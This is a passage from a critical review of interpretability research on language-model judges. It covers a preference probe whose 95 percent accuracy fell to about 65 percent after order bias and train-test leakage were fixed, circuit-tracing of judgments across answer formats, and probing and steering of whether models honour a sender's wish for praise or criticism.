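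These gains seem to contradict the absence of any gain on the Indic rubrics. Mukherjee and Sitaram reply that hidden states help whenever the error enters at the output stage, whether from badly calibrated rating probabilities or from surface features. That is plausible, but they offer it after the fact, and the surface-confound score could not have predicted Lai and colleagues' results. A simpler explanation is that the models in Lai and colleagues' study already produced ratings that correlated with people's, so there was a signal to improve.

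### A preference readout that fell from 95 to 65 percent

All these comparisons depend on evaluating the probe correctly, and one paper's history shows how badly this can go wrong. In April 2026, *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reported reading human preferences with 95.2 percent accuracy from Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. Kirin left Ouro unchanged and trained a small network, the evaluator, to compare Ouro's hidden states for two replies from HH-RLHF.

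The figure should have raised suspicion because, by the paper's own estimate, annotators disagree on 25 to 30 percent of such pairs, and models trained entirely for this task reach 72 to 75 percent. Kirin explained that the evaluator measured how consistently the model represented its own values rather than its agreement with noisy annotators, implying that the model had a steadier concept of preference than the people who labelled the data. Kirin withdrew this explanation in July, and a third version of the paper corrected the figures again.

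| Readout | First version (April) | Second version (July) | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator comparing two replies | 95.2% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe comparing two replies | 84.5% | 56.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear probe on one reply | 21.75% | 54.2% | 54.9% |

The evaluator's error came from the order of the replies. In the test, the preferred reply always came first. Let s(a, b) be the evaluator's score when a comes first, with a positive score favouring a. The score has two parts:

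content = [s(a, b) − s(b, a)] / 2, and order = [s(a, b) + s(b, a)] / 2.

Suppose s is 0.9 with the preferred reply first and 1.7 with it second. The evaluator favours whichever reply comes first. The order part is 1.3 and the content part is −0.4, so on content alone it favours the wrong reply. The April test used only the 0.9 and counted the pair as correct.

When Kirin reran the evaluator for the third version, it was right 94.9 percent of the time with the preferred reply first and 19.2 percent with that reply second. Judging by the content part alone gives 64.7 percent accuracy. The effect is easy to see across training.

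| Epoch | Preferred reply first (%) | Content part only (%) | Average order part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0 | 63.7 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6 | 65.0 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0 | 65.3 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0 | 65.3 | −0.12 |

The peak at epoch 2 follows the part due to reply order, while the ability to tell good replies from bad hardly changes. Kirin had checked that swapping the replies reversed the scores, and found correlations of −0.92 to −0.97 between scores in the two orders. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so this check could not detect a constant preference for the first reply.

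The linear probe had a different fault. Its input was Δ, the difference between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected replies. Kirin entered each pair twice, as Δ with the label "preferred first" and as −Δ with the opposite label, then split the rows randomly between training and testing. Many test rows were therefore mirror images of training rows. A linear probe without a constant term gives −Δ exactly the opposite score to Δ, so once it has memorised a training row, it also gets the mirror image right. Keeping both rows of each pair on the same side of the split reduced accuracy from 84.5 to 56.5 percent.

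The same kind of leak pushed the single-reply probe below chance, to 21.75 percent. For 74 percent of the test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set, with the same conversation and the opposite label. The probe tended to repeat the label it had learned for that conversation, which was wrong for the test reply. Kirin had published the result as a discovery about how the model encodes preferences.

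Another error made the July correction too low. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair differ only in the final reply, but the software kept only the first 384 tokens of each conversation, which made the inputs identical for 615 of the 8,000 test pairs. Another 34 pairs had identical texts to begin with. The probe gave all 649 a score of exactly 0, and the test counted each one as a mistake. Giving half credit for these ties, as for a coin toss, adds 324.5 to the July probe's roughly 4,522 correct answers and raises its accuracy from 56.5 to 60.6 percent. When Kirin kept the end of each conversation instead, a probe on all four loops also scored 60.6 percent, and one on the last loop scored 61.5 percent.

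Each of these checks would have missed the other errors. An evaluator can favour the first reply even when the data is split perfectly, and scoring both orders does not reveal a leak. Mukherjee and Sitaram's method averages over both orders before training, which leaves one row per pair and rules out both the order bias and the mirrored rows.

Kirin's corrected results also help interpret the absence of a gain on HH-RLHF. With 32,000 training pairs, the linear probe reached about 61 percent on that dataset, where the longer reply was preferred only 52.9 percent of the time. The probe can therefore decode some preference information there with little help from length, and Mukherjee and Sitaram's 55 to 56 percent may partly reflect smaller training sets or different models. The corrected results no longer support the claim in Kirin's title that preferences are encoded in the relation between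 two replies. The April version reported a 63-point advantage for comparing replies over judging them singly, but the corrected advantage on the last loop is 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

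## One judgment, different scores under different answer formats

A model used as a judge can also give contradictory answers when only the answer format changes. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, rated two matching sentences 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. *Judge Circuits* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) traces contradictions like this to the end of the model's computation. According to the paper, one part of the model computes a judgment that doesn't depend on the answer format, and other parts turn it into a number or a word, often badly. This is the most specific version so far of the hypothesis that models have a stable concept but a faulty output stage, because it identifies the components involved.

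### How much the format changes by itself

The two answers about the sentences could come from a single internal value. Suppose the model represents their similarity as v = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, gives the rating 1 + 4v, and answers "Yes" only if v is above 0.6. It will then give a rating of 3 and answer "No". But it would give the same two answers if v were 0.5 under the rating prompt and 0.3 under the yes-or-no prompt, so we can't tell from the answers whether the value changed between prompts. Either way, the value is inaccurate, because matching sentences should score close to 1.

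Some disagreement between formats arises only because formats lose detail. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score 15,406 replies to 4,000 requests in five formats. When the judges could only accept or reject, two or more replies tied for the top score on 77 to 78 percent of requests. A scale from 0 to 100 still left ties on 40 to 47 percent, because the judges mostly used multiples of five. When the researchers used one judge's scores to select half of the requests and the best reply to each, the selections from two formats shared only 15 percent of their replies on average. Random selections of that size would share about 7 percent.

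Gondara and colleagues always took the judge's most likely answer, and note that probability-weighted ratings would remove most of the ties. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues found that a reply can win a direct comparison against one with a higher rating. Rounding a single score can create ties but cannot reverse an order, so lost detail cannot be the whole explanation. The labels on the scale also matter. In *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (2024), ratings on a 5-point numerical scale agreed better with ratings on a 10-point scale than with ratings on a 5-point scale that used descriptions such as "Strongly Agree".

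### Tracing the connections that carry a judgment

Feldhus and colleagues looked for a judgment's *circuit*, a small set of connections inside the model that is enough to produce the judgment. Each connection, or edge, carries the output of one component to a later one. A component is either an attention head or an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately.

To test an edge directly, a researcher runs the model on one item that deserves a high rating and one that deserves a low rating, then repeats the low run with only that edge's signal replaced by its signal from the high run. If the rating rises, the edge carries part of the judgment. However, there are about 1.46 million edges to test for grammar judgments in Gemma-3-12B.

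Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these separate runs with an estimate. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust a model, shows how sensitive the output is to a small change at every point in the network. The estimate for an edge is then

effect ≈ (s_high − s_low) · g,

where s_high and s_low are the signals on the edge in the two runs and g is the sensitivity at the receiving component. If s_high = (2, 1), s_low = (0.5, 1) and g = (0.4, −0.3), the difference is (1.5, 0) and the estimated effect is 0.6. Restoring this edge should raise the rating by about 0.6. The rating here is probability-weighted, so it can change by fractions of a point.

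The estimate assumes that effects grow linearly, but often they don't. In a model small enough for Syed and colleagues to run the direct test, the estimates explained only 27 percent of the variance in the real effects and were about twice as large as those effects. The estimates still ranked edges well enough to recover known circuits better, on average, than a slower method.

The original method also adds up an edge's effects over all the words in the prompt, so a large positive effect at one word can cancel a negative effect at another. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues therefore scored each position separately in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025). To combine prompts of different lengths, they labelled stretches of text that play the same role. Feldhus and colleagues use the position-aware scores but count positions from the end of the prompt, which lines up the words of the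 instruction but not always those of the item being judged.

### Five models and five tasks

The models were Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion parameters), Llama-3.1 (8 billion), and Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion). Each gave ratings from 1 to 5 on five tasks: how grammatical a sentence is (CoLA), how consistent a second statement is with a first (MNLI), how similar two sentences are (STS-B), how positive a Yelp review is, and how helpful and aligned a chat reply is (RewardBench). Under a second set of prompts, the models answered with a category instead, which was "Yes" or "No" on most tasks and one of three labels on MNLI.

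For each task, the researchers paired items with opposite labels, such as a five-star and a one-star review. They left out two- to four-star reviews, which are the most likely to get a middling rating and an arbitrary "Yes" or "No".

To check a circuit, they started from the low run, restored the highest-scoring edges to their values from the high run, and calculated

share recovered = (rating after restoring − low rating) / (high rating − low rating).

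If the two ratings are 1.5 and 4.5, and restoring the edges gives 4.2, the circuit has recovered 0.9 of the difference. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference in the median pair. Gemma-3-12B needed 25 edges to recover 0.96 of it on MNLI.

The four exceptions were Gemma-3-12B on RewardBench and Yelp, and Llama-3.1-8B on MNLI and Yelp. Gemma's share stayed low on both datasets no matter how many edges the researchers restored. Llama's median share on Yelp peaked at about 0.40.

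High recovery shows that the edges can carry the judgment, but not that the model forms it there. On RewardBench, restoring the signal along five edges recovered the whole difference in Gemma-3-27B. Those edges are deep in the network, so restoring their signal may only copy in a judgment that earlier layers already made.

### A shared evaluator and its branches

The researchers then compared the circuit for ratings with the circuit for categories on the same task. They call the part in both circuits the Latent Evaluator and the rest the Task Formatter. In symbols, the shared evaluator is

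C_shared = C_rating ∩ C_category.

Under this definition, any overlap between two circuits counts as a shared part, whatever it does. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found that circuits for quite different language tasks all included every MLP in the model. Feldhus and colleagues also intersected circuits across three tasks, and the resulting evaluators consist mostly of MLPs, with no attention heads in three of the five models. The models may need some of these MLPs for almost any prompt.

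The researchers report that the version of the evaluator based on the top 50 edges is fully contained in the one based on the top 100, and so on up to 1,000. They present this as evidence that the evaluator is not an accident of the cutoff, but it has to be true, because the top 50 edges of any ranking are among its top 100 and the intersections are therefore nested too.

The layer positions also only partly fit the proposed order. Most of the shared part is in the middle and later layers, with format-specific processing at the end. But in Gemma-3-12B's grammar circuit, the three shared attention heads are in the last three layers, while all but one of the heads specific to ratings are in layers 6 to 26. We would expect the reverse if the branches came after the evaluator. The shared heads mostly pass information to the position where the answer will appear, a step both formats need.

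*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) gives independent evidence for a two-stage process in two models trained as judges. Vasava and Jiang inserted errors into summaries and found that attention heads up to about layer 15 of 32 locate the error and send the information to the final position. Later MLPs then assemble the rating there. The probability of any rating token stays near zero until about layer 22 and rises steeply around layers 25 and 26. This agrees with the gap in depth that Mukherjee and Sitaram found by copying hidden states between runs. But Vasava and Jiang used only ratings from 1 to 5, so their early stage could be specific to ratings.

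### Removing the evaluator

If the evaluator is specialised for judging, removing it should destroy the model's judgments and leave its knowledge intact. Feldhus and colleagues set the evaluator's outputs to zero and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random components. The judgments collapsed, while in four of the models, performance on exam questions and fact-checking dropped less than under random removal, except on one fact-checking test in Llama. But in Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on clinical knowledge fell from 79 to 18 percent, far more than under random removal.

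Those tests also involve judging which answer is right, so the researchers added one in which the model only had to complete factual statements, such as one naming a capital. The table gives the percentage it completed correctly.

| Model | Evaluator | Intact model | Evaluator removed | Random parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 44.7 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLPs | 62.7 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
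| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 60.3 | 49.7 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLPs | 62.3 | 54.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLPs | 59.3 | 46.3 | 62.3 |

In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, removing the evaluator wiped out nearly all recall of facts. The researchers still count these models as modular because removing random components did about as much harm, but that is a weak sense of the word. Losing any ten components may be too much for a model of this size, and a removal that ruins recall would probably ruin judgments too. In both Gemma models, the evaluator was more important for recall than random components were.

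Removing only Gemma-3-12B's three shared heads was more selective. It lowered scores on three sets of exam questions by 14 to 18 points but did not affect the recall of facts. Removing three random heads made no difference to the exam scores. Without the shared heads, the model could still tell true claims from false ones, which is surely a judgment, so it is unclear what these heads contribute.

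### Moving a judgment between formats

The most direct test of a shared judgment is to move it from one format to the other. Feldhus and colleagues took the evaluator's activations (the outputs of its components) from a rating prompt for a good item and copied them into a yes-or-no prompt for a bad one. If both formats use the same judgment, the answer should change from "No" to "Yes". The table shows the percentage of cases in which it did. For MNLI, the target was the label meaning that one statement follows from the other.

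| Model | CoLA | MNLI | STS-B | Yelp | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100* | 99 | 100 | 66 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25* | 4 | – | 0 | 22* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15 | 4 | 50 | 0 | 8* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92* | 4 | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 1 | 97 | 1 | 5* |

An asterisk marks combinations with 26 pairs or fewer. The transfer worked very well in Qwen2.5-7B, which always answered in the new format's vocabulary and never with "5". In the other four models, the transfer changed more than half the answers in only 2 of 19 combinations.

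The researchers attribute the failures to the output branches. They suggest that on MNLI, which has three competing labels, the transferred signal is spread across the labels and becomes too weak to determine the answer. Yet the transfer worked on MNLI in Qwen2.5-7B and mostly failed in Qwen2.5-14B on similarity, which has only two answers. For reviews and chat replies, they propose that the branches of larger models take in less of the copied pattern, but Gemma's success rate on Yelp was 0 percent at 12 billion parameters and 1 percent at 27 billion.

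They concede another explanation, that the evaluator's own activations differ between formats. In that case there would be no common judgment to transfer.

Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Copying activations from a confident "Yes" into a rating prompt usually raised the average rating slightly, but it changed the model's chosen rating to 4 or 5 in fewer than 7 percent of pairs, except for Llama on RewardBench (58 percent) and Gemma-3-12B on STS-B (38 percent). In Qwen2.5-7B, where the first transfer had worked well, the copying lowered the ratings for grammar.

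Steering experiments point to the same problem. The researchers averaged the difference between a model's activations for good and bad items on one task, then added twice that average to its activations while it did another task. A direction taken from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rating on MNLI from 2.75 to 4.94. In Gemma-3-12B, random vectors of the same size lowered ratings, so the effect depends on the direction. This is good evidence that different rating tasks share a direction from bad to good.

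A direction taken from yes-or-no similarity judgments, however, did not reliably raise similarity ratings in the same model.

| Model | Rating before steering | Rating after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.86 | 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.04 | 3.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.40 | 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.71 | 3.70 |

Feldhus and colleagues interpret this as support for their account, because the direction carries the judgment but cannot convert a category into a number. But the direction should not need to do that, because the steering acted on the evaluator and left the model's own rating branch to produce the number. If the evaluator represented "similar" in the same way under both prompts, steering it towards "similar" should have raised the rating. The simplest interpretation is that the two formats use some of the same components but encode the judgment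 in them differently.

### Circuits traced on reworded prompts

A circuit found with one template might depend on that template's exact words. The researchers therefore retraced the rating circuits of two models on three tasks after rewording the prompts. The milder rewording changed only the instruction, for example to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." The stronger one also rephrased the question and renamed the field labels, so that "Sentence:" became "Input:".

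Overlap here is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits of 100 edges each share 75, they contain 125 different edges in total, so their overlap is 60 percent. The table gives the overlap for the top 100 edges. Its second column compares circuits traced on two separate halves of the same data, with the original wording, to show how much circuits differ by chance.

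| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoLA | 76 | 68 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, STS-B | 75 | 60 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MNLI | 62 | 74 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B, CoLA | 35 | 56 | 34 |
| Gemma-3-12B, STS-B | 77 | 59 | 46 |
| Gemma-3-12B, MNLI | 65 | 54 | 43 |
| Mean | 65 | 62 | 42 |

On average, rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as changing the data did. Changing the data is a rather lenient standard for comparison, because each half has fewer items and the items differ. If wording has no effect, rewording a prompt while keeping its items should leave the circuit unchanged.

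Renaming the labels, such as changing "Sentence:" to "Input:", reduced the overlap by another 20 points on average, though a user would hardly notice the change. Circuits for different judging tasks overlap by 24 to 49 percent, so in five of the six rows the circuit overlapped with its original no more than it might with the circuit for another task.

Studies of other tasks disagree about how much wording matters. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), circuits found with paraphrased prompts overlapped by about 80 percent on average and varied less than those found with resampled data. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced how GPT-2 small, a much older model, matches verbs to their subjects. Their prompt templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but barely at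 all between groups. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes similar families of prompts on another task.

### The same circuit can give a different judgment

Even perfect overlap would not show that the judgment is stable. A model could use the same edges for both wordings of a question and still compute a similarity of 0.5 for one and 0.3 for the other, just as a pocket calculator uses the same circuitry for 7 + 8 and 7 + 9.

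Low overlap also does not show that the judgment has changed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found pairs of circuits for a single task that shared 49 to 67 percent of their components but only 4 to 6 percent of their edges. Conversely, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found circuits that shared most of their components with hand-mapped circuits but did not reliably reproduce the model's behaviour.

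Verdicts themselves do change with the wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two instructions that asked for the same thing. To allow for a judge's variation on identical prompts, they calculated

cost of rewording = agreement with itself on the same wording − agreement across wordings.

If a judge repeats its verdict 95 percent of the time on one wording and 85 percent of the time across two, rewording lowers its consistency by 10 points. Of the four tasks, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 had the largest drop, about three times the next largest. It still had the largest drop after Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to two categories, so the finer scale is not the only reason. The kind of mild rewording of rating prompts that barely disturbed the circuits in two models therefore often alters ratings in others.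 Nobody has yet measured the effects on circuits and ratings in the same models.

### Whether the output stage loses the judgment

If the output stage is faulty, the internal signal should be more accurate than the answer. Feldhus and colleagues tested this by reading one number from a single attention head in the evaluator and correlating it with human labels. They had trained this readout to reproduce the model's own ratings, without human labels. They compared it with the model's most likely rating, its probability-weighted rating, and a probe that, like Girrbach and colleagues' probe, was trained on human labels.

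On RewardBench, the readout correlated better than the most likely rating in four of five models, but the largest gain was 0.022. The weighted rating, which uses only the output, beat the readout in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Even the probe with labels beat the weighted rating in only five of them. In these models, most of the judgment evidently reaches the output probabilities, and choosing a single answer discards some of it.

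The researchers conclude that the judgment can be read out independently of the requested format. But they took the readout only from rating prompts, so its correlations cannot show whether it would give the same value under a yes-or-no prompt. Taking the readout for the same items under both prompts would distinguish the steady value from the shifting one in the example of v = 0.5 and v = 0.3.

The evidence is weakest for what users want. Four of the five tasks concern grammar, logic, similarity or the tone of a review, and only RewardBench contains preferences between replies. On RewardBench, activation transfer changed 5 to 41 percent of verdicts in models other than Qwen2.5-7B, and 200 edges were not enough to recover Gemma-3-12B's ratings. The readout's correlation with the labels was 0.30 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 for sentence similarity. The RewardBench prompt also has the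 model rate only how "helpful and aligned" a reply is, which it can judge by a general standard without knowing what a particular user wants.

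## Whether the sender of a message wants praise or criticism

Someone who shows off a finished birdhouse may want praise or criticism. A general standard of helpfulness can't determine which, because senders differ. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether language models encode this wish and whether their replies respect it. It is the most direct comparison so far between an encoded wish and a model's behaviour.

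### Two messages with the same ending

The messages in each pair in the study differ only in their opening and share an ending, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The sender who wants recognition begins, "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one," while the sender who wants an evaluation begins, "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish."

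Kwon wrote pairs like this for 60 objects and took the hidden state at the last position before the reply. Both messages in a pair end with the same words, so any difference between their hidden states must come from the openings.

A probe could still succeed by learning particular phrases. If "be blunt" appears with a birdhouse in training and with a short story in the test, the probe only has to recognise the phrase. Kwon therefore wrote eight differently worded openings for each wish, trained the probe on seven pairs of openings and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each pair. A bag-of-words classifier was right 48 percent of the time on the same test, about chance, so vocabulary learned from seven pairs did not help with the eighth.

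In Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model with 36 layers, the probe was right 74 percent of the time at layer 6, 94 percent at layer 18 and 100 percent at layer 24. With shuffled labels, it never exceeded 61 percent at these layers. When Kwon deliberately used messages whose vocabulary revealed the answer, the probe scored 100 percent even at layer 6. The gradual rise in the main test therefore suggests that the model computes the distinction over many layers. Probing the same model before its training as an assistant already gave 99 percent accuracy.

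Because its score is perfect, the probe gives the same output for all eight openings when the wish is the same, and a different output when the wish changes. It therefore meets both conditions for stability on these messages.

These 120 messages are a narrow test, though, because they contain only 16 openings, all from one template family. Training on seven wordings of each wish can itself make a probe stable. Bag-of-words is also a weak baseline, because the openings state the wish almost outright and anything that represents the meaning of sentences should place "be blunt" close to other requests for criticism. A sentence-embedding model, which turns a sentence into a vector that reflects its meaning, would be a harder baseline. Kwon used one to classify replies, but not as a baseline for the probe.

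Openings that ask for an evaluation also differ from those that seek recognition in that they contain an instruction, so a probe might only be detecting instructions. To rule this out, Kwon rewrote the recognition-seeking openings as requests too, such as asking the model to celebrate and give no notes. At its best layer, the probe was right 96 to 100 percent of the time in four models, compared with 69 percent for a bag-of-words classifier.

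### Feedback nobody asked for

Kwon counted a reply as honouring a wish for recognition if it acknowledged the object without offering feedback or help. Qwen2.5-3B did this for 65 percent of the 60 messages. In its other replies, it offered feedback the sender hadn't asked for.

A list of typical phrases was used to identify replies that offered feedback. To check this method, three people, including Kwon, rated 60 replies without knowing which came from a steered model. The results matched their majority verdict for 88 percent of these replies.

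The table shows how often the model honoured the wish under different conditions, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Condition | Recognition honoured (%) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 65 | 53–77 |
| Vague nudge | 45 | 33–58 |
| Explicit instruction | 93 | 87–98 |
| Steering | 98 | 95–100 |
| Explicit instruction and steering | 100 | 100–100 |

The nudge, an instruction to "consider what this person is looking for", apparently made the replies worse than no instruction did, although the sender's wish was the same in both conditions. The intervals for the two conditions overlap slightly, so this drop is less certain than the improvements. Kwon suggests that the model treats an instruction to pay attention as permission to help. The study reports only the replies, not whether the nudge also changed the probe's output.

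Kwon also never asked the models what the sender wanted, so the probe's results can be compared with the models' replies but not with their stated judgments. Jang and colleagues found that a model can label a user's preferences almost perfectly and still not use the labels when it replies, so asking the model directly might have revealed the birdhouse maker's wish as well as the probe did.

For steering, Kwon used the direction given by the probe's weights at layer 30:

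h′ = h + c · n · û.

Here û is that direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the hidden states at that layer, and c is the strength. The model's replies fulfilled 82 percent of wishes for recognition at c = 0.5 and 98 percent at c = 1, but became incoherent at c = 1.5.

These pushes are large, since the added vector at c = 1 is as long as a typical hidden state. If the vector is at right angles to the original state, the new state is 41 percent longer and points 45 degrees away from the original. The model may never reach such a state when it reads an ordinary message.

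### Six models

Kwon repeated the experiment with five more models. The probe was 100 percent accurate in all five, and bag-of-words stayed near chance. The replies varied much more between models. The table gives the percentage of wishes for recognition that each model met, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65 (53–77) | 98 (95–100) |
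| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 (47–72) | 95 (88–100) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 (45–68) | 85 (75–93) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 (72–92) | 90 (81–97) |
| Mistral-7B | 88 (80–95) | 92 (83–98) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93 (87–98) | 96 (91–100) |

The first three models often gave unwanted feedback, and steering clearly improved them. The other three already mostly followed the sender's wish, so there was little for steering to correct. A seventh model, Qwen2.5-32B, fell between the two groups, following the wish 78 percent of the time.

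For Qwen2.5-3B and Llama, Kwon chose the steering layer and strength on half of the objects and tested them on the other half. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 70 to 100 percent and Llama from 53 to 87 percent. For the other four models, Kwon chose the steering layers on the same messages used to measure the results, so their figures may be slightly too high.

Model size explains little about which models respond as the sender wishes. Kwon describes these as the larger and more mature models, with Mistral-7B as the one exception, but Phi-3.5-mini did best of all with only 3.8 billion parameters. The models may just differ in how readily they offer feedback to anyone.

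To look for a deeper cause, Kwon predicted, in a registration made before the test, that the direction for intent would line up more closely with the direction separating acknowledging first words from feedback-offering ones in models that honour the wish. The absolute cosine between the two directions, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are parallel, was 0.14, 0.30 and 0.00 for the three models that honour the wish and 0.12, 0.06 and 0.07 for the three that often don't. The groups overlap, and Kwon reports the test as inconclusive. Why some models act on the encoded wish more than others remains unexplained.

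### Wishes the sender does not state

People often only imply a wish like this. In another set of messages, the sender mentions only that the object is a birthday present for their mother or that it is going in a portfolio. Kwon labels the first as a wish for recognition and the second as a wish for evaluation. Probes recovered these labels 87 to 95 percent of the time across the six models, compared with 65 percent for bag-of-words.

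The labels are debatable, since someone making a present for their mother might want to hear about a loose nail before the birthday. A probe that matches the labels may have detected only what people usually want in each situation.

Messages about birthday presents also sound warmer than messages about portfolios, so the probe might only be detecting warmth. Kwon therefore wrote warm and neutral messages for each wish, trained a probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. It was right 83 percent of the time in Qwen2.5-3B and 63 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe could separate the wishes perfectly when all the messages had the same tone, whether warm or neutral.

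So the probe detects more than warmth, but changing the tone without changing the intent lowers its score by 17 points in one model and 37 in the other. I think this is a better guide to stability than the perfect scores on stated wishes, because the test messages differ from the training messages in more than their wording. The Llama result is not far above chance.

Kwon also tested probes trained on the templates with 23 hand-written messages, including one from a sender announcing six months of sobriety. The probes classified all 23 correctly. The set is tiny, and the person who designed the templates also wrote the messages, so Kwon treats the test only as a check that the result isn't peculiar to the templates.

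### Decodable before steering works

If the fault lies in the output stage, a probe should be able to decode the wish at an earlier layer than the one where it begins to affect the reply. Kwon compared the probe's accuracy with the effect of steering at each of several layers. Without steering, Qwen2.5-3B gave recognition in 65 percent of the cases where the sender wanted it, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 57 percent.

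| Model | Layer | Probe accuracy (%) | Honoured when steered there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11 | 76 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 | 100 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33 | 98 | 88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 99 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 | 100 | 87 |

In Qwen, the sender's wish can be fully decoded at layer 24, but steering has almost no effect there and works perfectly at layer 28. When Kwon applied the model's output layer to intermediate states, words that open an acknowledgment, such as "Congratulations", also became more probable only at layer 28. The pattern is much weaker in Llama, where steering at layer 10 already raised the share from 57 to 77 percent. Kwon counts this as no recovery only because the confidence intervals overlap.

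A simpler explanation for the delay is that the effect of steering Qwen at layer 24 could fade in later layers, even if the model normally uses information about the sender's wish from that layer onwards. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that the effect of steering a model at a single layer disappeared within a few layers, whereas the effect of steering across a range of layers lasted until the output.

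Kwon accepts that the delay doesn't prove the model discards the wish, because the same delay is common for features that models do act on. Running the same comparison on one of those features would show whether the delay is unusual. Switching off individual attention heads in the late layers did not locate the fault either. At best, it improved one reply in 16, and switching off an early-layer head as a control did equally well.

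### When steering overrides the sender

Steering towards recognition can harm senders who want criticism, even if it helps those who want recognition. When Kwon applied the same steering to messages that ask for an evaluation, the share of replies offering feedback fell from 77 to 7 percent and from 80 to 12 percent in the two smaller Qwen models, and from 68 to 42 percent in Llama.

The next table combines these figures with the earlier ones and averages the results for the two Qwen models. Its last column is the mean of the two columns before it, so a model that never offered feedback would score 50.

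| Model | Steering | Recognition honoured (%) | Requested feedback offered (%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B and 7B | None | 62.5 | 78.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B and 7B | Towards recognition | 96.5 | 9.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 57.0 | 68.0 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Towards recognition | 85.0 | 42.0 | 63.5 |

Steering made the Qwen models' replies depend less on what the sender wanted and hardly changed Llama's score. The unsteered replies were also better than the 65 percent figure suggests. All three models offered feedback considerably more often to senders who had asked for it, even though the messages ended identically. So the wish, or something closely tied to it, already affects the unsteered replies, and Kwon's description of it as "discarded" is too strong.

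Kwon argues that the direction carries intent and does more than suppress feedback, because it lies almost at right angles to a direction fitted to the replies themselves (cosine 0.09 to 0.13). But *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) warns that the angle between a probe direction and a steering direction need not measure how closely they are related. The loss of requested criticism doesn't settle the question either, since it would occur whether steering had overwritten the sender's wish with a wish for praise or had simply suppressed feedback.

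Kwon removed the first sentence of each reply to test whether steering only makes the model open with congratulations. The effect was just as large in Qwen2.5-7B, which counts against that explanation, but it shrank from 7 replies to 4 in Llama. The test was inconclusive in Qwen2.5-3B.

### Random directions and longer replies

Any large push might change how often a model offers feedback. Kwon therefore compared the learned direction with 48 random directions of the same length. The measure was

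S = feedback replies when steered towards evaluation − feedback replies when steered towards recognition,

counted over 24 messages. In Qwen2.5-3B, the learned direction gave 17 − 3 = 14, and the strongest random direction gave 13. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 19 − 3 = 16 and 15. The learned direction came first among 49 both times, which would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time. Its lead was one reply in 24.

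Most random directions changed the replies much less than that, so the learned direction is unusual. But if a random direction can change the replies almost as much as the learned one, a large steering effect alone is not good evidence that the direction encodes a wish.

Qwen2.5-3B's lead also disappeared when replies were lengthened from about 45 tokens, as in these tests, to 100. S fell to 4, while the strongest random direction reached 12. The model acknowledged the object, as intended, but then went back to offering feedback, which appeared in 17 of 24 replies instead of 3. The 98 percent success rate, measured on replies of 40 tokens, therefore describes little more than how replies begin. The effect lasted better in Qwen2.5-7B, where S was still 14. Llama's learned direction did no better than the strongest random one in short replies but beat it 7 to 3 in longer ones.

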